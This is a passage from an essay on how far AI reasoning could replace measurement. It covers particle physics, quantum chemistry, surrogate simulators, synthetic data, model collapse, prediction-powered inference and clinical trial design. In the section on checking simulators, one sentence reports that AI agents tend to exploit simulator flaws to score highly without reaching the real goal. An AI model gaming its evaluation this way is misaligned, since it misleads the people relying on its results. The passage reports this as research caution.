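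*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, an earlier online discussion, offers a more modest argument. A machine at Cornell University had found simple laws of motion from recordings of moving equipment such as pendulums. One commenter reasoned that if a narrow program can do that much faster than people, we should think it more likely that a superintelligence could manage the apple. The result should raise the odds a little, but the Cornell researchers had chosen equipment whose motion shows the laws clearly, and had supplied the mathematical building blocks. One of Yudkowsky's defenders declined to argue for the three frames, saying that the larger point about wasted evidence doesn't depend on them. That seems right, so the larger point is reasonable but the apple is a poor example of it.

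### Laws and starting conditions

For some questions, experiments only save computation, because scientists could work out the answer from known laws and a few existing measurements. Every hydrogen atom is like every other, so physicists can use the laws of physics and a few measured constants to calculate the colours of light hydrogen gives off. For the solar system they also need a starting state, but a short list of the masses, positions and velocities of the Sun, planets and larger moons is enough to predict eclipses centuries ahead.

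The starting state of a human cell takes much more information to specify. Each of the cell's two sets of DNA has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 6 billion bits, and any two people's DNA differs in millions of places. The cell also contains billions of protein molecules of thousands of kinds. Amodei says that the protein measurements he once collected did not show which types of cell the proteins came from, which part of the cell they were in, or what stage of growth and division the cell had reached. Nobody can derive these facts from the laws of physics alone, because the laws permit cells with many different contents.

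Some of life's features seem to be accidents of history. Amino acids come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. The two forms behave almost identically under the laws of physics, so as far as anyone can tell, life made from right-handed amino acids would work just as well. A mind that knew those laws and had unlimited computing power could work out that life probably has to use one form, but it would still have to examine an organism to learn which.

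One reader of Amodei's views thought that a superintelligence would need to collect some more data, but that human needs are a poor guide to how much. This is a better argument than the postcard. Someone who knows the laws can often learn several things from one measurement, as when a program works out a protein's shape from its DNA sequence. Better reasoning could therefore replace a good many experiments in biology, including experiments that people now think essential. It cannot replace the measurement that shows which mutations a particular patient's tumour has. (Simulating a whole cell from physical law would also take far too much computing, but that obstacle is a separate one.)

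### Rival theories of particles

Particle physicists, by contrast, have little trouble with the starting state, because they can set up the same collision billions of times, but they do not have all the laws. Their best theory, the Standard Model, covers 25 known particles and leaves out dark matter, among other things.

In 2012 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, found the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, recalls that by then there was little doubt that it existed. Without the Higgs, or something else with the same effect, the equations give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies the LHC could reach, so theorists knew that the collider would find something. Physicists still had to measure the particle's mass.

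Many of them also expected more particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs. The theorist Edward Witten had suggested in 1981 that such particles would explain why the Higgs is so light compared with the enormous energies at which gravity should become important for single particles. Here the equations gave no impossible results without the extra particles, but a light Higgs without them looked like an unnatural coincidence. The LHC has found none of them. The theorist Mikhail Shifman asked Wolchover at the time how to "guess something about nature" without guidance from experiment.

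The failure did not eliminate the theories, because most of them leave the masses of the new particles adjustable, as Vulcan's was. A theorist whose particles fail to appear can make them heavier, and the theory will fit all the data again, because heavier particles have less effect on collisions. An undiscovered particle of mass M changes the results of collisions at energy E by a fraction of roughly (E/M)², with mass and energy in the same units. If M is ten times E, the change is about 1%, close to the limit of what the LHC can measure in many kinds of collision. If M is a thousand times E, the change is one part in a million. Wolchover notes that the masses could in principle be up to a million billion times what the LHC can produce.

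AI now sorts the debris from existing collisions more accurately than earlier methods did. So far, Wolchover reports, the more accurate the results become, the better they match the Standard Model. Matt Strassler, a physicist affiliated with Harvard, thinks that signs of lighter unknown particles could still be hidden in the data. If so, better searching would find them. To look for heavier particles, physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, want a 91-kilometre collider that would reach about seven times the LHC's energy near the end of the century. CERN's member countries will not formally commit to it before 2028, and the theorist Adam Falkowski told Wolchover that there are no hints of anything within the collider's reach.

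AI is also doing some theoretical work. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, discusses how an OpenAI model found and proved a simpler version of a formula that physicists use to make predictions about particles. This needed no new data, because the formula follows from theory that physicists already had. Jared Kaplan, a former physicist who co-founded Anthropic, told Wolchover there was a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. Even if he is right, more theorists would mainly produce more theories that fit the existing data.

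The Standard Model contains about twenty numbers, such as the masses of particles, that the theory does not fix, so physicists have had to measure them. A deeper theory that gave several of these correctly, with nothing left to adjust, would deserve belief before anyone built another collider, for the same reason that general relativity did in 1915, when it accounted for Mercury's orbit with nothing to adjust. Theorists have looked for such a theory since the 1970s without success. Perhaps they have not been clever enough, or perhaps the numbers are accidents, like life's use of left-handed amino acids, and no theory can derive them.

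## Can simulated or synthetic data replace measurements?

When scientists know the laws and the starting conditions, they can calculate an answer, such as the energy of a molecule, instead of measuring it. Computers now do most of these calculations, and people often call the output synthetic data. They also use that term for the output of generative models, which are trained on a collection of records and produce new ones that resemble them, much as a language model produces text. A simulation works out the consequences of known laws, so it can reveal facts that nobody has observed, provided the laws are right. A generative model has only its training data and the assumptions its designers built in.

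### The cost of computing a molecule

Physicists have known the Schrödinger equation, the law that governs electrons in ordinary molecules, since 1926. In principle, a chemist could use it to predict whether a drug will bind to its target instead of running the experiment, but the exact calculation is far too large.

Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing them among the available orbitals (the states an electron can occupy). Each orbital can hold one electron of each spin, "up" and "down". *Ab initio Calculations of Optical Properties of Clusters* (2016) gives the number of arrangements for m orbitals, a up-electrons and b down-electrons as

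C(m, a) × C(m, b)

where C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a orbitals out of m. Propane has 26 electrons, 13 of each spin, and the simplest usable description gives it 23 orbitals. C(23, 13) is 1,144,066, and its square is 1.3 trillion. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, described a calculation of this size as the largest yet reported. *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2025) has since moved the record to about a thousand times as many arrangements. Butane, which has one more carbon atom than propane, needs 14 quadrillion. Each further carbon atom multiplies the number by about 11,000, so a computer a thousand times faster would not gain even one atom.

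Clever methods can greatly reduce the computation needed. Loos and colleagues showed that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of propane's electrons noticeably affect its energy, and they got almost the exact answer using only those. The computation such methods need still grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, though more slowly than for an exact calculation.

Most chemists instead use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces all the arrangements of electrons with a single quantity, the density of electrons at each point in space. Its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation term. Nobody does, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations, often by comparing them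 with experiments.

The approximations used in chemical simulations are usually too rough to replace laboratory measurements. Chemists want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 kilocalories per mole changes it more than a hundredfold. According to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025), these errors cause computer searches for new molecules to send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

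Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term, using about 400,000 energy differences computed by slower and more accurate methods. On a standard collection of 55 tests, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the more computationally demanding methods in their comparison. Its average error in predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms was 0.92 on 183 molecules. Adding 17 molecules whose electrons behave in a way that the training data did not cover raised the average to 1.23, so the error on those 17 must have averaged about 4.6.

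Computing replaced measurement in this case because the Schrödinger equation is right and the slow methods solve it well for small molecules. A fast method trained on their results learned most of what the slow methods could have calculated, except for the kinds of molecule missing from those results.

### Checking a simulator against the laboratory

DFT is still too slow to follow thousands of moving atoms for long, so researchers train surrogates, which are fast models that approximate a slow calculation. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, note that surrogates for the forces between atoms match the accuracy of the quantum calculations they are trained on. These surrogates also inherit the errors of those calculations.

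The usual tests may not reveal these errors. According to *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026), public leaderboards most often rank surrogates by how closely they match a database of DFT results. A surrogate that reproduced the DFT results exactly, including their errors, would therefore rank first.

Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025), in *UniFFBench*, compared six surrogates with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two failed on more than 85% of the minerals, either because the simulation broke down or because its results were far off. The other four had average density errors of up to about 10%, whereas practical work tolerates 2–3%. Two newer surrogates, trained on far more DFT results, completed every simulation but still missed the density by 5.3% and 6.9%. The model with the most accurate densities was unreliable in other ways, and ORB did well on structure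 but got the stiffness of minerals wrong by more than 80%. The early part of a simulation gave no clear warning that it would fail.

A few measurements can correct many predictions when physical theory connects them. Kellner and colleagues trained a group of surrogates on several kinds of quantum calculation and adjusted their combination to fit measured properties of simple solids and molecules. The adjusted combination predicted the density and structure of liquids as accurately as the best available quantum method, although these properties were not used in the adjustment. The surrogates also disagreed more where the predictions were less reliable, so chemists can use the disagreement to find where a new measurement would be most useful.

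Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters that reduce the number of experiments, and warn against treating them as equal replacements. They note that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score highly without achieving the real goal. Even when no agent exploits such flaws, if someone simulates a million designs and picks the best, the chosen design is likely to be one that the simulation overrated. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) similarly argues that simulations help where experiments are expensive but introduce their own biases.

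### New crystals on a computer and in a furnace

In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in Nature that their system, GNoME, had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they considered the most stable. GNoME altered known crystals to produce candidates and used a neural network to estimate their energies. The researchers then checked the promising candidates with DFT calculations and trained the network on the results before the next round. They counted a crystal as stable if its computed energy was lower than that of any mixture of other compounds it could break down into.

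Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the method finds real materials. It is weaker evidence that the rest are real, because chemists usually make the easy compounds first. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials scientists who examined part of the list in 2024, found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

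On the same day as the GNoME paper, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory. Software picked the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The researchers reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable, and the paper described them as novel.

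Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the X-ray evidence and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions assumed that each element occupies its own set of positions in the crystal, but in real samples, similar metals often share positions at random. Heat favours this mixing, which the stability calculations ignored. A mixed crystal can give an X-ray pattern close to that of the predicted, orderly one, and the automatic analysis could not tell them apart. Ceder replied that a person could have analysed the patterns better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

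The critics seem right about novelty. Mannan and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests, where density errors were typically two to three times as large for minerals with this kind of disorder. More robots would not have solved the A-Lab's problem, since it had plenty of new measurements and misread them. A better reasoner might well have noticed from the same patterns that the crystals were mixed.

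### Records that a model makes up

A generative model is fitted to data, not derived from laws of nature. Suppose a researcher measures the blood pressure of 20 patients, whose readings typically differ from the population average by 10 units. Her estimate of the average has a typical error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 units. She then fits a bell curve to the 20 readings and generates 10,000 synthetic patients from it. Their average will be almost the same as that of the original 20, so its typical error is still about 2.2 units. But if she treats the synthetic patients as real, she will calculate an error of 0.1 units, which is about 22 times too small.

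A more sophisticated generator would not change this. Its output is a processed version of the training data, so by the data-processing inequality it carries no information about the population beyond what the data and the built-in assumptions already contained. Those assumptions may be valuable, and generated records can be a convenient way to give them to a learning program:

- Known symmetries. Turning a molecule around does not change its energy, so rotated copies teach a program something that physicists already knew. The assumption has to be true, however. A program that learns handwriting from rotated digits will confuse 6 with 9.
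- Rare cases. If 50 of 10,000 scans show a rare tumour, a program can be right 99.5% of the time without ever reporting one. Adding altered copies of the 50 makes it pay attention to them. A form of the tumour that none of the 50 shows will still be missing.
- Privacy. A hospital that cannot publish its records may be able to publish generated ones with similar patterns, which lets outsiders study information they could not otherwise reach. Generators sometimes reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly, and adding noise to prevent this also blurs the rare patterns.

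Generated data can also help when something outside the model checks them. AlphaZero could learn chess from games against itself because the rules determine who wins. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which language models improved by training on synthetic data that the researchers could verify. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. But checking a claim about a patient's survival requires observing whether the patient survives, which is the measurement the synthetic data were meant to replace.

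### Training on one's own output

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that language models degrade when each generation learns only from the output of the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text generated by the first, and so on. When they prompted the models with a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Rare things disappear first, because a sample often leaves them out and the next model then cannot learn that they exist.

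The blood-pressure example shows how errors build up. Suppose a researcher has 100 real readings, so her average is off by about 1 unit. She generates 100 synthetic readings around that average, discards the real ones, and estimates the average again. Every round adds a new random error of about 1 unit, and nothing corrects the earlier errors. After 100 rounds, the estimate is off by about √100, or 10 units. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the readings for each round, assuming the researcher knows the spread.

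| Readings used in each round after the first | Real readings in total | Typical error after 100 rounds | Typical error using only the real readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 99 synthetic, 1 new real | 199 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 90 synthetic, 10 new real | 1,090 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 synthetic, 90 new real | 9,010 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All earlier readings, plus 100 new synthetic | 100 | 1.3 | 1 |

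Research since 2024 is broadly consistent with this pattern. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that accumulating real data can reduce it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, the kind used to generate images, remained stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh. In the thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference to the outcome. In the table, for example, the error with 1% real data stops growing, but only once it reaches about 7 units.

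Other researchers have concluded that mixing doesn't prevent collapse, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Some people mean that performance keeps getting worse, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In the last row of the table, the error settles at 1.3, so there is no collapse in the first sense. There is in the second, because the researcher has 10,000 readings by then, and 10,000 real ones would have given an error of 0.1.

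Better training methods can also delay the damage. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a method that ignores the words a model is most confident about, and reports that models can then train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. This is useful for companies that train on web pages and cannot tell which ones a machine wrote. A scientist who knows which of her records are real can train on those alone, which gives better results in every row of the table.

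### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Predictions can add information when they concern real cases that nobody has measured. DeepMind improved AlphaFold 2 by having it predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, then retraining it on the confident predictions and the measured structures. The predictions were synthetic, but the protein sequences were real and new to the program.

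Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced under that name, uses unmeasured cases to estimate quantities such as an average. Suppose scientists want to know how much of a forest has disappeared. They have satellite images of 100,000 parcels of land and a model that predicts the loss on each parcel from its image. They can afford to visit 100 parcels, chosen at random. The method has three steps:

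1. Average the model's predictions over all the unvisited parcels. Say this gives a loss of 12%.
2. On the visited parcels, compare the predictions with what the visitors found. Say the model predicted 11% on average and the true figure was 14%, so it was 3 points too low.
3. Add the average error to the average prediction, which gives 15%.

In symbols, with f for the model, x for what is known about a case, y for its measured value, n measured cases and N unmeasured ones:

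estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x) over the unmeasured cases + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x)) over the measured cases

The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the second term removes any bias. Its variance is

σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the predictions and σ_e² is the variance of the model's errors. Taking 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval. When N is very large, the first part almost vanishes and only the model's errors matter. If the model were wrong by exactly the same amount on every parcel, σ_e² would be zero and a single visit would be enough.

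Now suppose the predictions explain 75% of the variance in the measured values, so that σ_e² is a quarter of the variance σ² of the values themselves. With 100 measured cases and plentiful unmeasured ones, the variance of the estimate is 0.25σ²/100, which equals σ²/400. An ordinary average would need 400 measured cases to do as well, so the effective sample size is 400. In general it is

n / (1 − R²)

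where R² is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Predictions that explain half of it make 100 cases worth 200, and predictions that explain 90% make them worth 1,000. The unmeasured cases have to be numerous, too. With an R² of 75% and the best weighting of the predictions, 100 measured cases are worth about 160 if there are only 100 unmeasured ones, about 314 if there are 1,000, and about 388 if there are 10,000.

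*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces this arithmetic to survey statisticians of the 1970s, and modern machine learning mainly supplies better predictions. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) also show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the factor 1 − R² is a limit when the aim is to estimate an average, meaning that no other method that is right on average in large samples can get more out of the same predictions.

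So intelligence helps by raising R², up to a ceiling that depends on what x contains. If patients' records could explain at most 30% of the variation in how long they live, the best possible model would make 100 deaths as informative as about 143 would be without it. Any further gain would require measuring something else about the patients.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real datasets where they knew the answer. To establish that certain chemical changes to proteins happen more often in regions without a fixed shape, they needed 316 measured examples with AlphaFold's predictions and 799 without them. To show that more than 20% of galaxies are spiral, they needed 189 labelled images instead of 449. They needed 21 labelled examples instead of 35 for a question about deforestation in the Amazon, and 764 instead of 900 for one about gene activity. The savings ranged from about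 15% to 60%. When they treated the predictions as measurements, the resulting confidence interval missed the true value in every application.

Poor predictions can make estimates worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that if predictions are unrelated to the outcome, the usual methods, which use the data to decide how much weight to give the predictions, do worse than ignoring them. Even useful predictions help only above a minimum number of measured cases. Scientists must also test the model on cases it was not trained on, or its errors will look smaller than they are.

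### When the measured cases are unlike the rest

The method's accuracy depends on how scientists choose which cases to measure. Suppose the model predicts an average loss of 12%, but scientists check only the 20% of forest parcels that lie near roads because the others are hard to reach. Near roads, the true loss is 3 points higher than the model predicts, while on remote parcels it is 2 points lower. The true average is therefore 12 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2, or 11%. The scientists find an error of 3 points, add it to the model's average and get 15%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 12%. Visiting 10,000 parcels near roads would only narrow the interval around 15%.

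Reweighting can fix the estimate if some visits reach remote parcels. With 80 visits near roads and 20 elsewhere, each remote visit counts for 4 and each visit near a road for a quarter, so that the weighted sample has the same share of remote parcels as the forest. The correction becomes −1 point and the estimate becomes 11%. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the model's errors vary equally in both places, the 100 visits give only about as much precision as 31 random ones. Reweighting can't help if nobody visited a remote parcel.

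Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that reweighting works when the scientists know how the two groups differ and when cases with the same x have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups. The data often cannot show whether the second condition holds. For example, patients may stop coming to a clinic because they feel worse, and their records may not mention it, as the hospital's records omitted severity. The patients who remain will then make the model look too pessimistic or too optimistic, and nobody can tell by how much.

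Unequal sampling is harmless, and even useful, if scientists plan it. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that a simple random sample is often inefficient, and that researchers can use what they already know about the cases to choose which ones to measure. They might visit more of the parcels whose satellite images are hard to interpret, then weight the results using each parcel's known chance of selection.

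Correcting for changes over time requires similar assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model to estimate how much plankton an underwater camera had photographed in 2014, and corrected its count using images that people had labelled in 2013. The model's average error in 2013 would have been misleading because plankton was not equally common in the two years. They instead assumed that plankton and debris each looked the same in both years, and used the 2013 labels to work out how often the model mistook one for the other. Hand-labelled images from 2014 confirmed the result. If a new species had arrived that the model took for debris, the corrected count would have been too low, and only new labels could have revealed the error.

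A model can predict ten-year survival for patients who started a new drug two years ago, but no ten-year outcomes have been measured for them, so researchers cannot calculate the model's average error and correct for it. They can check its errors on patients who took older drugs, but they then have to assume that the new drug does not change those errors.

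## Could better reasoning replace clinical trials?

Doctors need to know whether a new drug helps before they can say how long patients taking it will live. They usually find out by running a randomised trial comparing it with a placebo or the existing treatment, because random assignment keeps confounding from distorting the comparison. But the trials that lead to a drug's approval often take years and enrol hundreds or thousands of patients.

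### Why trials are large and slow

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by δ units on average, and patients' readings vary around their group's average with a typical spread of σ. With n patients in each group, the difference between the two averages has a typical random error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial succeeds if the observed difference is more than 1.96 times this error. For a 90% chance of success with a drug that works, the true difference has to be another 1.28 errors larger, or 3.24 errors in all. Solving for n gives

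n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 21 × σ²/δ² patients in each group

If the standard deviation is 10 units, a trial needs 21 patients in each group to detect a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 units, and 525 in each group to detect one that lowers it by 2 units.

In a survival trial, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. The hazard ratio is the death rate among treated patients at any moment divided by the rate among the others, so a ratio of 0.8 means that the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth. When two equal groups have D deaths between them, the logarithm of the estimated ratio has a typical error of about 2/√D. The same reasoning then gives

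D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio. The formula also works for heart attacks, fractures or any other event that patients either have or avoid. The table shows how many patients a trial would need to produce enough deaths if 2% of untreated patients die each year.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patients, if each takes part for five years | Patients, if each takes part for one year |
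|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,787 | 42,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.8 | 845 | 9,800 | 47,000 |
| 0.7 | 331 | 4,100 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 1,200 | 5,900 |

This supports an argument by Amodei, who accepts that bureaucracy delays trials but thinks much of their slowness comes from having to measure the benefits of drugs that barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Trials of drugs with much larger effects would need far fewer patients, and he thinks they could realistically take about a year per drug, with many drugs in testing at once.

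His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months by his count. Of the roughly 43,000 people in the main Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 162 fell ill after a placebo and 8 after the vaccine. An effect that large would have been obvious from far fewer cases. But the trial was also quick because the virus was spreading fast enough to infect 170 participants in under four months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted two months of safety records for at least half the participants, and a better vaccine could not have shortened that wait.

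In a 2026 interview, Amodei repeated the idea that better drugs would shorten trials to about a year. Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so companies can tell early which drugs are likely to work. About 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But these trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years because fractures are infrequent, and they cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

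The rat studies make companies more confident that a drug works, but they don't make the drug prevent more fractures. Amodei's argument was about stronger drugs, so the osteoporosis example doesn't refute it, but it does show that confidence alone doesn't shorten a trial. Trials of stronger drugs can also take longer as existing treatments improve. When a good treatment exists, researchers often cannot ethically give high-risk patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. If the old drug has already halved the fracture rate and the new one halves it again, the trial still needs 88 fractures, but they occur half as often.

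### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

A drug normally passes through three phases of trials. Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands.

By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs had passed Phase I, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with 40–65% of drugs historically. In Phase II, their success rate was only about 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives an industry average of 29% for that phase, but adds that the PitchBook analysts who made the comparison counted only ten completed trials. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, so there are too few trials to show whether AI has helped in Phase II.

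*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that the drop occurs because the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, and AI seems good at designing molecules that pass such tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on how the disease works. Part of the Phase I advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most of these projects chose targets and chemistry that scientists already understood, where safety problems are less likely.

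Several AI-linked drugs have failed because they weren't effective enough. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists one from Recursion that showed little benefit and another from BenevolentAI. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the most closely watched candidate with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the highest dose (95% interval 11 to 186) and fell by 20 ml on placebo (−116 to 76), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The difference is about 119 ml, with an interval from roughly −11 to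 248, so chance could still account for it.

A Phase III trial of 320 patients began in September 2026. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, but the study is expected to run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Much of that time will therefore go to recruiting patients and running 47 hospital sites. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told the same outlet that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate. The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

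Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo, and the FDA should decide in early 2027. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined physical simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Its head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug".

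Zasocitinib is also a good test of the argument about effect size. To detect a difference between 70% and 12%, a trial needs only about ten patients in each group. Takeda, which now owns the drug, based its application on nearly 3,000 patients. Some were needed for comparisons with an existing drug, but a company also has to look for harm. If a side effect occurs in a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing none among n patients is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So a company that gives a drug to 3,000 people and sees no liver failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1 in 1,000. However effective a drug is, if people will take it for years against a disease that is not life-threatening, international guidelines ask for about 1,500 people to have taken it. That includes at least 300 for six months and 100 for a year.

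If AI could forecast which trials will fail, companies could at least run fewer trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a Copenhagen company, BioinvestGPT, that simulates trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and it got five of the first six right. Forecasts made in advance are much stronger evidence than explanations afterwards. Still, random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and an informed investor would do better than chance. Even a very good forecaster would only help companies choose which drugs to test.

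### Predicting each patient's outcome

A more modest use of prediction makes the trial itself smaller. Before a trial starts, researchers train a model on patients from earlier trials who received a placebo. The model then predicts how each new participant would do on placebo, given his or her age, test results and medical history. Companies call this prediction the patient's "digital twin". A method called PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), from the company Unlearn, uses it in three steps:

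1. Predict every participant's outcome before anyone receives treatment.
2. Assign participants to the drug or the placebo at random, as usual.
3. Compare the two groups, adjusting each patient's result for the prediction.

A patient who does badly on the drug counts less against it if the model predicted that she would do badly anyway. As in prediction-powered inference, predictions that explain a share R² of the variance in outcomes multiply the number of patients needed by 1 − R². If R² is 30%, a trial that would have needed 525 patients per group needs 368. Researchers could instead keep 525 patients on the drug and cut the placebo group to 283, so that a larger share of volunteers receive the treatment.

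Even a bad model doesn't bias the comparison. It makes its predictions before patients are randomly assigned, so its errors are spread equally across both groups, apart from chance. But a bad model can still leave the trial too small. If the researchers planned for an R² of 30% and got 10%, their chance of detecting a real effect would fall from 90% to about 82%.

The gain from AI is smaller than 30%, since statisticians have long adjusted for simple measurements such as age and how ill patients are at the start. If those explain 20% of the variance in outcomes, ordinary adjustment already brings each group down to 420 patients, and the model reduces it by only another 52. The time saved comes from recruitment, since each patient's treatment lasts as long as before. At 30 new patients a month, a trial of 1,050 people takes 35 months to fill and a trial of 736 takes about 25.

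Regulators accept this approach because it doesn't require them to trust the model. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency gave PROCOVA a favourable opinion for Phase II and III trials with continuous outcomes, such as memory scores. The FDA's 2023 guidance also allows researchers to adjust for characteristics recorded before treatment if they specify the method in advance. Neither document counts the predictions as extra patients. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a seven-step credibility assessment for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety or effectiveness (Singh 2026, *AI in drug discovery*).

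### Borrowing patients from the past

Researchers can go further and leave out the placebo group. In an externally controlled trial, everyone gets the drug, and researchers compare them with similar patients from earlier trials or hospital records. This can cut the number of volunteers by half or more, but without random assignment, the groups may differ for many reasons. Care improves over the years, people who volunteer for trials tend to be fitter than those who do not, and trial doctors may scan for tumours on a different schedule, which changes when they notice that a cancer has grown.

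These differences are often large. In the 1970s the statistician Stuart Pocock examined 19 cases in which a cancer research group had given the same treatment in two consecutive trials. The death rate ranged from 46% lower to 24% higher in the second trial, and four of the 19 differences were too large to attribute to chance. In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared studies of six treatments. Researchers concluded that the treatment worked in 44 of the 56 studies that used past patients as controls, but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials.

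Data from more past patients does not solve this. Suppose the spread of patients' outcomes is 10 units, and the average outcome on placebo typically differs by 1 unit from one trial to the next. The earlier trial's average then predicts the new one's with a typical error of at least 1 unit, so even a million placebo patients from the earlier trial are worth at most 10²/1², or 100, new ones.

External controls can be enough if a drug's effect is far larger than any plausible difference between the groups. Infants with the severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease, rarely survive long without a breathing machine. In a trial of the gene therapy Zolgensma, 20 of 22 infants were alive at 14 months without permanent ventilation, compared with about a quarter of 23 untreated infants in an earlier study. That difference was convincing without a randomised placebo group.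 The FDA took much the same view in 2023 draft guidance, but warned that in many other situations an external control is unlikely to give convincing evidence.

### Imitating a trial with health records

When a drug is already in use, researchers can try to reproduce a trial from records without treating anyone. They describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, what the drug would be compared with and when follow-up would begin, then apply those rules to the records. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation.

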